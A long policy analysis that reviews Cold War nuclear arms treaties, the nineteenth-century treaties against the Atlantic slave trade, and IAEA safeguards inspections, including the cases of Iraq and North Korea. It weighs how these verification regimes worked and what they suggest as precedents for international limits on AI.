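In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements, one of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. Satellites could count launchers, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries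 fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of their long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, set lower ceilings and limited the number of warheads per missile. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides largely kept to it until 1986.

*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges that SALT did little to reduce arsenals but argues that it prepared the way for later cuts. This is plausible, because the talks gave the two governments shared definitions and a standing commission for complaints about compliance, and later negotiators built on both.

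The other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might be tempted to strike first and then fend off a weakened retaliation. The other side would respond by building more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

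In 1983 American satellites detected a serious violation of the ABM Treaty, a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The United States had found the violation in time, but getting the Soviet Union to reverse it took six years and a change of Soviet leadership.

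### Inspectors at missile bases and factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of these missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

For thirteen years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that closely resembled one in the banned SS-20, so the inspectors measured what came out and could X-ray some of it. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on allowing a handful of inspections a year.

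The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, down from roughly 10,000 or more, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads, as the treaty counted them, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Advance.hr, *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore*, 2026). The two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year, and each could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors learned the number but not the design, which made inspection less dangerous for the side being inspected. The two countries completed more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

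The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Around 300 stations monitor for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and nine, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has openly done so. On-site inspections, which could help establish whether a suspected test took place, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

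### Why the number of warheads fell

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that it had about 12,187 in January 2026. People who cite arms control as a precedent for AI often credit the treaties with this fall of more than 80 percent.

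The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War did more than treaties to shrink the American stockpile. According to the data site Voronoi, the stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s. It had shrunk to about 23,000 by the mid-1980s as the military retired older weapons, though no treaty at the time limited how many warheads a country could own. It then fell from about 21,400 in 1990 to 11,500 in 1993, before START entered into force in December 1994.

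Much of that second drop followed an exchange of promises in the autumn of 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons. He announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and overseas bases, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts. The two leaders signed nothing and arranged no inspections. The INF Treaty and START, which did have inspections, required the two sides to destroy missiles, launchers and bombers but let them keep the warheads.

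The treaties still had some effect. START legally required a minimum level of cuts in long-range forces and set a timetable for them, and its inspections showed each side that the other was making them. New START probably also stopped the two countries from adding warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they could. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimated just before the treaty expired that each could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. Neither did so while the treaty was in force, though neither had an urgent reason to.

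The nuclear powers did not need friendly relations to reach agreements, either. In *Institutional Resilience, Deterrence and the Transition to Zero Nuclear Weapons*, Kühn counts eight milestone agreements between 1963 and 1991 and five between 1992 and 2015, four of which extended or adapted older ones. He suggests that an even balance of power made agreement easier, though he acknowledges that the pace differed only slightly between the two periods.

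### How the agreements came apart

Of Kühn's eight Cold War agreements, only the 1963 test ban and the NPT still operate.

| Agreement | In force from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | In force |
| SALT I freeze on launchers | 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | United States left in June 2002 |
| SALT II | Never | United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
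| INF Treaty | 1988 | United States left in August 2019 |
| START | 1994 | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Never | Widely observed |
| New START | 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |

The United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that had not yet taken effect and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. President Vladimir Putin later presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia tested the cruise missile in October 2025 over a claimed 14,000 kilometres.

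The INF Treaty broke down over a violation. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so they could not settle the dispute. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine with conventional warheads and deployed it to Belarus.

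New START's inspections ended well before its limits did. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. Before the treaty expired, Putin proposed that both sides voluntarily observe them for another year. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump rejected the offer, while Moscow maintains that it never got an answer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference that spring, said the two countries did not have even a mutual understanding on limits. By December they had still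 not begun negotiations.

A rapid increase in deployed warheads after New START's expiry would suggest that the treaty had restrained both sides. But the expiry also ended the official figures that were the best evidence of how many warheads each side deploys. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on those figures and now have to rely on estimates.

The United States wants the next agreement to include China. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently refused three-way reductions because it still has far fewer warheads than either country. China's position resembles that of the Soviet Union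 in 1946, which was also behind and did not want an agreement to freeze the gap.

Other arsenals are growing too. France has announced an increase, and Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. Worldwide, the number of warheads in military stockpiles rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. The overall total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

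The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop its build-up, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. In a small sign of movement, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

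The moratorium on testing is also under strain. The United States has threatened to resume tests "on an equal basis" with others, and accuses China of setting off a ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, which would be about one fifteen-hundredth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. At a UN event in October 2026, the American official Christopher Yeaw argued that the treaty's monitoring cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). He has a point about very small ones, but the United States is one of the nine countries whose failure to ratify the treaty keeps on-site inspections from starting.

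### Did the powers ever give up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues recognize that several of these agreements look like exceptions to their claim, and they try to explain them away. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they already had more useful nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people thought they would be effective. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences in 1972, when they did not work well, and the United States left the treaty once they began to look viable. START limited warheads when extra ones added little, because each side could already retaliate after any attack.

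The INF Treaty fits the same pattern. Both countries could reach the same targets with missiles on submarines and aircraft, or with longer-range missiles on land. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe fits less easily, because under it countries destroyed about 70,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons that armies considered essential. But the treaty capped the number of weapons without restricting the development of better ones. Kühn adds that the West had already achieved part of its aim in 1988, when Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw forces from Eastern Europe.

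The ABM Treaty is a better counter-example than Emery-Xu and colleagues allow. Article V forbade the two sides to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, whereas they describe the treaty as a limit on deployment. In the 1980s, Reagan hoped that space-based defences would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and his administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow tests in space. Congress resisted, and the tests stayed within the older interpretation. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev offered very deep nuclear cuts if Reagan would confine the work to laboratories for ten years, but Reagan refused. The treaty, agreed when the technology looked poor, did restrain its later development, but Reagan would not accept a tighter limit once he thought the technology promising.

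The end of nuclear testing is probably the strongest counter-example. Testing was the main way to show that a new warhead design worked, and the United States began its moratorium in 1992, when it had yet to build much of the computer simulation capability that now replaces tests. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so stopping preserved its lead. China had carried out only about 45 when it stopped in 1996, so it gave up more. Even so, all five recognised nuclear powers kept the warheads they had already tested, and China has been able to expand its arsenal without openly testing again.

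The claim therefore holds in its narrow form, but it is hard to disprove, because almost any weapon that a government agrees to limit can look replaceable or not very useful in hindsight, and there are only about a dozen cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no precedent for verified limits on the major powers. Under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia opened missile bases to each other's inspectors for most of the period from 1988 to 2020. Those treaties limited a mature technology, of which both sides already had more than enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI could reach a similar plateau, where a more capable system is no longer worth the extra risk, but they say nobody yet knows whether it will.

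## Case history of the treaties against the Atlantic slave trade

Britain sought to end the Atlantic slave trade entirely through treaties, the oldest agreements against trafficking, and the trade was over by the late 1860s. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, limited weapons that both sides wanted to keep. Like the Palermo Protocol, the slave trade treaties obliged governments to police private traders. They also let one country's officers board another country's ships and bring those ships before a court, a power the Protocol does not grant.

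### Sixty years of trade after Britain's ban

SlaveVoyages, a database that historians have compiled from records of about 36,000 slaving voyages, puts the number of captives shipped from Africa to the Americas between 1501 and 1866 at 12.5 million. Because the records are incomplete, that total includes voyages that the researchers infer took place, about one in eight. By their estimates, about 2 million captives left Africa in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, 1.9 million between 1801 and 1825, 1.8 million between 1826 and 1850, and fewer than 230,000 after that.

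Britain banned its subjects from the trade in 1807, when its ships were carrying about half of all captives. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808. Yet total traffic hardly fell for four decades, because Portuguese, Spanish and Brazilian traders took over the business. Roughly a quarter of all the people shipped across the Atlantic as slaves left Africa after the British ban.

Promises by other governments made little difference either. The European powers condemned the trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 but set no date for ending it. According to *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez 2008), more than twenty countries, including every Atlantic sea power, had signed treaties against the trade by the early 1840s. Later that decade, traders were still shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa.

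### How the treaties worked

During the Napoleonic Wars, the Royal Navy could seize slave ships as enemy shipping. That right ended with the wars, and a slave ship could then escape a British patrol by flying another country's flag. Britain needed permission from each foreign government to stop its slave ships lawfully.

Britain tried to buy that permission. In 1814 Spain turned down a loan of ten million Spanish dollars, and France turned down a choice of cash or a Caribbean island. Portugal depended on British support, and in 1815 it agreed to ban the trade north of the equator in return for £300,000 and relief from a loan. The ban left most of Portugal's trade untouched, since Brazil lies mainly south of the equator. Spain accepted £400,000 in 1817 and promised to end its trade everywhere by 1820.

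Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also signed treaties with Britain in 1817 and 1818 that created a mutual right of search. Under each treaty, a warship from either country could stop the other's merchant ships if its officers had reasonable grounds to suspect slaves were on board. British warships made nearly all the captures, and their crews received a share of the proceeds.

A small British crew then sailed the captured ship to a mixed court, which had one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country, and the one chosen cast the deciding vote. There was no appeal. If the court condemned the ship, the two governments auctioned it and split the money, and the captives received certificates of freedom. The court could not try the crew, and many of them went back to slave trading.

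Martinez counted the outcomes at each court:

| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released |
|---|---|---|
| Freetown, Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 |
| Havana | 48 | 7 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 |
| Luanda, Angola | 5 | 6 |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 |

The courts were less balanced than the treaties provided for. Tropical disease killed many officials, and Britain replaced those it lost faster than other countries did. In the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown, British judges decided 81 of the 109 cases alone. The British and Brazilian judges disagreed in ten of the others, and each time the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country.

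Under the early treaties, a court could condemn a ship only if it had slaves on board when the navy caught it, so a slaver could wait off the African coast with an empty hold until the patrol had gone. In the early 1820s Spain and Portugal agreed to let the courts condemn ships that had carried slaves earlier in the same voyage. Spain accepted an "equipment clause" in 1835, and Portugal in 1842. Under it, shackles, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew needed could be enough to condemn an empty ship. The courts condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives aboard.

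In 1818 Russia proposed a more ambitious system, in which an international body with its own council, courts and navy could search ships under any flag. The British government doubted that anyone could set up or run "so novel and so complicated a system", and kept to treaties with one country at a time. Those treaties left gaps, which traders exploited by carrying several flags and sets of papers.

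### What the courts and the patrols achieved

The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people. Martinez calls them the first international human rights courts and calculates that in their busiest years they dealt with one in five or six known slave ships. She warns that this share is probably too high, because the database of known ships draws partly on court records and so is more likely to include captured ships than others.

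Other legal scholars are less admiring. *International criminal law and the slave trade* describes her view as optimistic. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which examines four cases from Freetown, argues that whether captives went free depended on whether the navy had lawfully searched and seized the ship, not on their rights as human beings. In one case, the judges wrote that they were "reluctantly compelled" to give back the *Maria da Gloria*, a ship with Portuguese papers that was carrying captives, because the navy had caught it south of the equator.

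This criticism is more about whether the courts count as human rights courts than about their effect on the trade. A Stanford summary of Martinez's later book, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law*, calls the courts "crucial". Her 2008 article is more careful about their effect, conceding that it is hard to separate from other causes and that the trade ended only when the countries involved enforced their own laws.

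The Royal Navy's West Africa squadron, which also took ships to purely British courts, had a wider reach. It patrolled with fewer than ten ships before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* credits it with seizing about 1,600 ships and freeing 150,000 to 200,000 people between 1808 and 1863, while traders shipped an estimated 3.2 million. The squadron therefore freed about one captive for every twenty that traders shipped.

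Counting rescues leaves out the voyages that traders never attempted. Slave prices rose during the campaign, and insurance became more expensive and sometimes unavailable. Edward Butterfield, a captain who captured forty ships between 1840 and 1842, told Parliament that the slaves on the last of them had waited fourteen months on shore because no ship could get away. But other witnesses said that the patrols made traders pack captives in more tightly. William Smith, a former judge at Freetown, called the campaign a failure, "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply". In March 1850 the House of Commons voted by 232 to 154 to continue the campaign. Brazil, the largest buyer, closed its market later that year.

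### Brazil

Brazil became independent from Portugal in 1822 and, in return for British recognition, signed a treaty in 1826 that made the slave trade illegal from 1830. A Brazilian law of November 1831 went further and declared that almost anyone brought into the country as a slave from then on was free. Imports dropped for a few years, partly because planters had stocked up before the ban, and then recovered as coffee growing spread. Traders landed roughly 750,000 people illegally over the next two decades, usually without interference from officials. Brazilians still describe something done only for show as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", a phrase often traced to this law.

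Britain also undermined its own campaign. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the extra duties on foreign sugar, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply as plantations there expanded.

In 1845 Brazil declared that the treaty of 1826 had lapsed and closed the court at Rio, as Sullivan records in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*. The British Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which allowed the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and take them to British courts. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil's parliament passed a new law against the trade that September, and the government enforced it. The number of enslaved people brought to Brazil fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

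Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, attribute Brazil's decision to British coercion. Some historians of Brazil give more weight to domestic conditions. Many Brazilians blamed slave ships for a yellow fever epidemic that began in 1849, others feared slave revolts, and the government did not want a conflict with Britain when war with Argentina seemed likely. The timing suggests that the naval raids at least hastened the decision.

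But warships in the harbours could not have kept smugglers off thousands of miles of coast for long. Brazil's own officials kept them away once their government wanted them to. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan similarly found that the patrols had at best modest success in reducing the trade, and that the large fall followed Brazil's law. The Aberdeen Act was one of the pressures that led to that law.

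### Cuba and the United States

After Brazil closed its market, Cuba was the last large buyer. Spain had accepted British money and banned the trade from 1820, yet SlaveVoyages' *The Intra-American Slave Trade Database* dates the peak of direct arrivals from Africa to Cuba to the following forty years. Spanish officials in Cuba depended on the planters' support. A Spanish law of 1845 forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves, so a captive who reached an estate was effectively beyond rescue.

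Many slavers bound for Cuba used the American flag. The United States had made slaving punishable by death in 1820, but it refused to let the Royal Navy search its ships. Such searches had helped cause the War of 1812. American warships brought 103 slavers to trial between 1837 and 1862, and the courts imposed the death penalty only once. For years American law also did not cover empty ships equipped for slaving. A captain could sail to Africa under the American flag, which kept the British away, and switch to another flag once he had loaded his captives.

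Britain tried to search ships in Cuban waters in 1858 but withdrew because the American reaction was so hostile. In 1862, during the Civil War, the Lincoln administration agreed to a treaty with Britain that created a mutual right of search and mixed courts. Most of the Southern senators who would have opposed it had left Congress. The new courts never heard a case, because the American side of the trade collapsed almost at once. Spain acted against imports of enslaved people to Cuba in 1867, and the Atlantic trade ended. Slavery remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

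### What the campaign cost Britain and why it persisted

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The items they list add up to 1.95 percent, which matches their total only if the 0.17 percent for reduced exports to West Africa is left out.

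Nearly all of the cost to Britain was lost business. Enforcing the treaties through diplomacy, courts and warships cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year. Losing the slave trade, including supplies sold to slavers, cost 0.55 percent, and lower exports to Britain's own sugar colonies cost another 0.54 percent. The estimate also includes the compensation that Parliament granted British slave owners in 1833, which was a cost of ending slavery in the empire.

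Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who stood outside the established Church. Many believed that God would punish England for the sin of slavery. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, which was more than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither party could safely defy them. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed to cut the duties on slave-grown sugar. Kaufmann and Pape use the term "saintly logroll" for a bargain in which a governing party adopts a committed minority's moral cause to keep power. Gwee and Tan studied how members of Parliament voted on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main influence.

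Other historians emphasise profit or empire. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition served Britain's industrial capitalists. Kaufmann and Pape regard this theory as discredited, because British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06 and their share was rising. More recently, in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, Leon-Ablan (2026) argues that the war with Napoleon was central to winning Parliament's support for the ban, because Britain had captured colonies with vast areas of unused sugar land. Slaves sent there would have produced sugar that competed with the older islands' crop.

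French and American critics at the time suspected the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas. Britain did acquire bases in West Africa, and it took Lagos in 1851, partly in the name of suppressing the trade. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the bases lay far from the valuable shipping routes and had little use beyond suppressing the trade until the 1880s. Wartime advantage may well have helped the 1807 ban pass, but it cannot explain why Britain was still paying for patrols fifty years later.

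### Britain's dealings with weaker states and with equals

Britain used force mainly against countries that could not fight back. When Portugal resisted a stronger treaty, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to seize Portuguese slave ships, and Portugal signed in 1842. Britain treated Brazil the same way. It gave way to France and the United States. France had accepted mutual searches in 1831, on condition that each country tried its own ships, but British boardings angered the French so much that the two governments suspended the arrangement in 1845. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States protested.

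Some cooperation with these stronger powers still worked. Few slavers used the French flag after 1831, even after the searches stopped, because France agreed to station its own warships off the African coast. In 1840 the British and American commanders there agreed to hand over any slavers they caught that fell under the other's authority. The American government disowned the deal the next year, but in 1842 it promised by treaty to maintain its own squadron. Each country was willing to police its own ships, though the American patrols were often weak. The United States participated fully only after a change in its domestic politics that Britain had not caused.

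This history is therefore better evidence of what a dominant power can impose on weaker states than of what equals can agree to. Even for imposition, it is only one case, and Kaufmann and Pape know of no other that clearly qualifies as costly moral action on this scale. The United States and China could perhaps press smaller countries to accept limits on AI, but neither could treat the other as Britain treated Brazil. The closer parallel is Britain's experience with France and the United States, where each country policed its own ships.

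### The agreements of 1904 to 1949

At the end of the nineteenth century, campaigners turned to what they called the "white slave traffic", the recruitment of women and girls for prostitution, often abroad. Governments responded with a series of treaties.

| Agreement | Main promises |
|---|---|
| 1904 | Share information, watch ports and railway stations, help victims return home |
| 1910 | Punish anyone who procures a girl for prostitution, or a woman by force or fraud |
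| 1921 | Protect boys as well, and raise the age limit from 20 to 21 |
| 1933 | Punish procuring a woman for prostitution in another country, even with her consent |
| 1949 | Replace the earlier treaties, cover both sexes, and punish running a brothel |

None of these agreements gave foreign officers a right of search or set up an international court to free victims. Each government enforced its own laws, and the League of Nations, which oversaw the treaties between the world wars, could do little more than collect and publish reports. The United States and Britain never joined the 1949 convention, and fewer countries joined it than later joined the Palermo Protocol.

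The effects of the early treaties against trafficking in women are largely unknown because nobody had measured the traffic beforehand. In the 1920s the League of Nations sent investigators, some of them undercover, to 28 countries. Their 1927 report found that a considerable traffic continued more than twenty years after the first agreement, notably from Europe to Latin America. The report couldn't show whether the traffic would have been larger without the treaties. Later comparisons are also difficult because the Depression and stricter immigration rules changed how many women travelled abroad.

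The Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as a condition in which someone exercises any of the powers of ownership over a person. Its parties promised to abolish slavery "progressively and as soon as possible", but set no deadline. Britain had wanted to treat slave trading at sea like piracy, which would have let any navy stop a slave ship, but other governments refused. Ethiopia did not effectively abolish slavery until 1942, Saudi Arabia until 1962 and Mauritania until 1981.

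The convention may still have worked by embarrassing governments. In 1927 judges in Sierra Leone, where the busiest mixed court had once sat, ruled that owners in the country's interior could use reasonable force to recapture runaway slaves. The ruling humiliated the British government, which had championed the convention a year earlier. Slavery in the interior became illegal on 1 January 1928, and more than 200,000 people gained their freedom.

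## Inspection records: violations found and missed inside the NPT

Under the slave trade treaties, a British officer could board a Spanish ship and look in its hold. The NPT's safeguards give the IAEA a comparable right to enter the nuclear plants of members without nuclear weapons. The agency's inspection records show more directly than case histories whether a government kept its promise. Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria all broke their safeguards agreements in ways that pointed to a weapons programme. North Korea was the only one of the five first caught by routine inspections.

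### How safeguards work

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep a ledger of everything that arrives, leaves or changes form. Inspectors compare the ledger with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. As long as these are intact, inspectors have what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" and don't have to measure the contents again. If they lose that continuity, they have to find and remeasure the material.

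The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a government might cheat, such as falsifying the ledger, borrowing material from another plant for the day of an inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

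Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time for other governments to respond. The table shows the glossary's estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components. Beside them are the detection goals that Lyman (2005) describes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a loss |
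|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A government that had already built and tested everything else it needed for a bomb could turn the most dangerous materials into finished components before inspectors were due to notice any missing. The estimates behind this do not include the time needed to assemble the bomb.

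### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator measures what is in the plant and compares it with what the books say should be there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and equipment.

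A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The glossary gives the expected error at such a plant as 1 percent, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, for a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. This is a standard deviation, so in about one year in three the books would be too high or too low by more than 80 kg even if nobody had taken anything.

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If someone took exactly that much, the alarm would have only an even chance of going off. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be twice as large, about 263 kg, which is enough for more than thirty bombs. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation in 1990 for a plant at Rokkasho in Japan and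 got 246 kg.

Anyone trying to take 200 kg of plutonium out of Rokkasho would also have to get past cameras and radiation detectors. More frequent inventories help too, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. But accounting alone cannot rule out that someone has taken enough for a bomb. Fortunately, few countries without nuclear weapons have ever reprocessed fuel, and only Japan among them has built a plant on this scale.

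Lyman, a critic of reprocessing at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how slowly real discrepancies came to be resolved:

- By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its equipment and recover what had stuck inside, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million, and in late 1996 it announced that the figure was below 10 kg.
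- In January 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received since 1977. It later explained all but 59 kg, mostly as plutonium lost in waste.
- At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. The material accountants were the first to notice, but only after eight months.

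Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium went into a weapon. The cases suggest that a plant operator can leave a bomb's worth of plutonium unexplained for years without the IAEA declaring a violation.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq built its weapons programme where inspectors were not looking, so it didn't need to exploit measurement errors. It had joined the NPT in 1969 and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed one of them in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began to enrich uranium in secret. Its main method used giant electromagnets, a technique from the American bomb project of the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared fuel, while Iraqi scientists did weapons work in other buildings on the same site.

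The programme came to light after about nine years, and only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors far wider powers than the NPT does, and foreign intelligence and a defector also helped them. That June a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had also planned to misuse its declared material. In August 1990 it had started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb, relying on the months between inspections. Allied bombing ended the project in January 1991. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

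The IAEA had mostly checked whether a country's declaration was correct. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, it also tried to check whether the declaration was complete. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a country reports more of its activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. They can also take dust samples from surfaces, because enrichment plants leave microscopic uranium particles that are very hard to clean up.

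The protocol is voluntary, and it does not let inspectors search a whole country. Lyman reports that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that it could not ensure inspectors would find every secret site.

Inspectors can also be right when they find nothing. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

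The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and could draw a conclusion about 175 of them. The other 15 still had an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which gives inspectors too little information. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, breaks down the 175. For 75 countries, all of which had the Additional Protocol, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 92 others, it concluded this only about the material they had declared. The remaining eight were India, Israel, Pakistan and the five recognised nuclear powers, where safeguards cover only selected sites or items. The IAEA therefore expressed confidence that a country had no secret programme for only about two-fifths of those it inspected.

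### North Korea

North Korea is the best evidence that inspectors can catch a false declaration. It joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within eighteen months, but the agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then North Korea had been running a reactor at Yongbyon for about six years. It told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

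Inspectors wiped surfaces in the Yongbyon plant and sent the dust to laboratories. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The samples suggested several separations over about three years. Within months of the first inspection, the agency knew the declaration was false, but it could not tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

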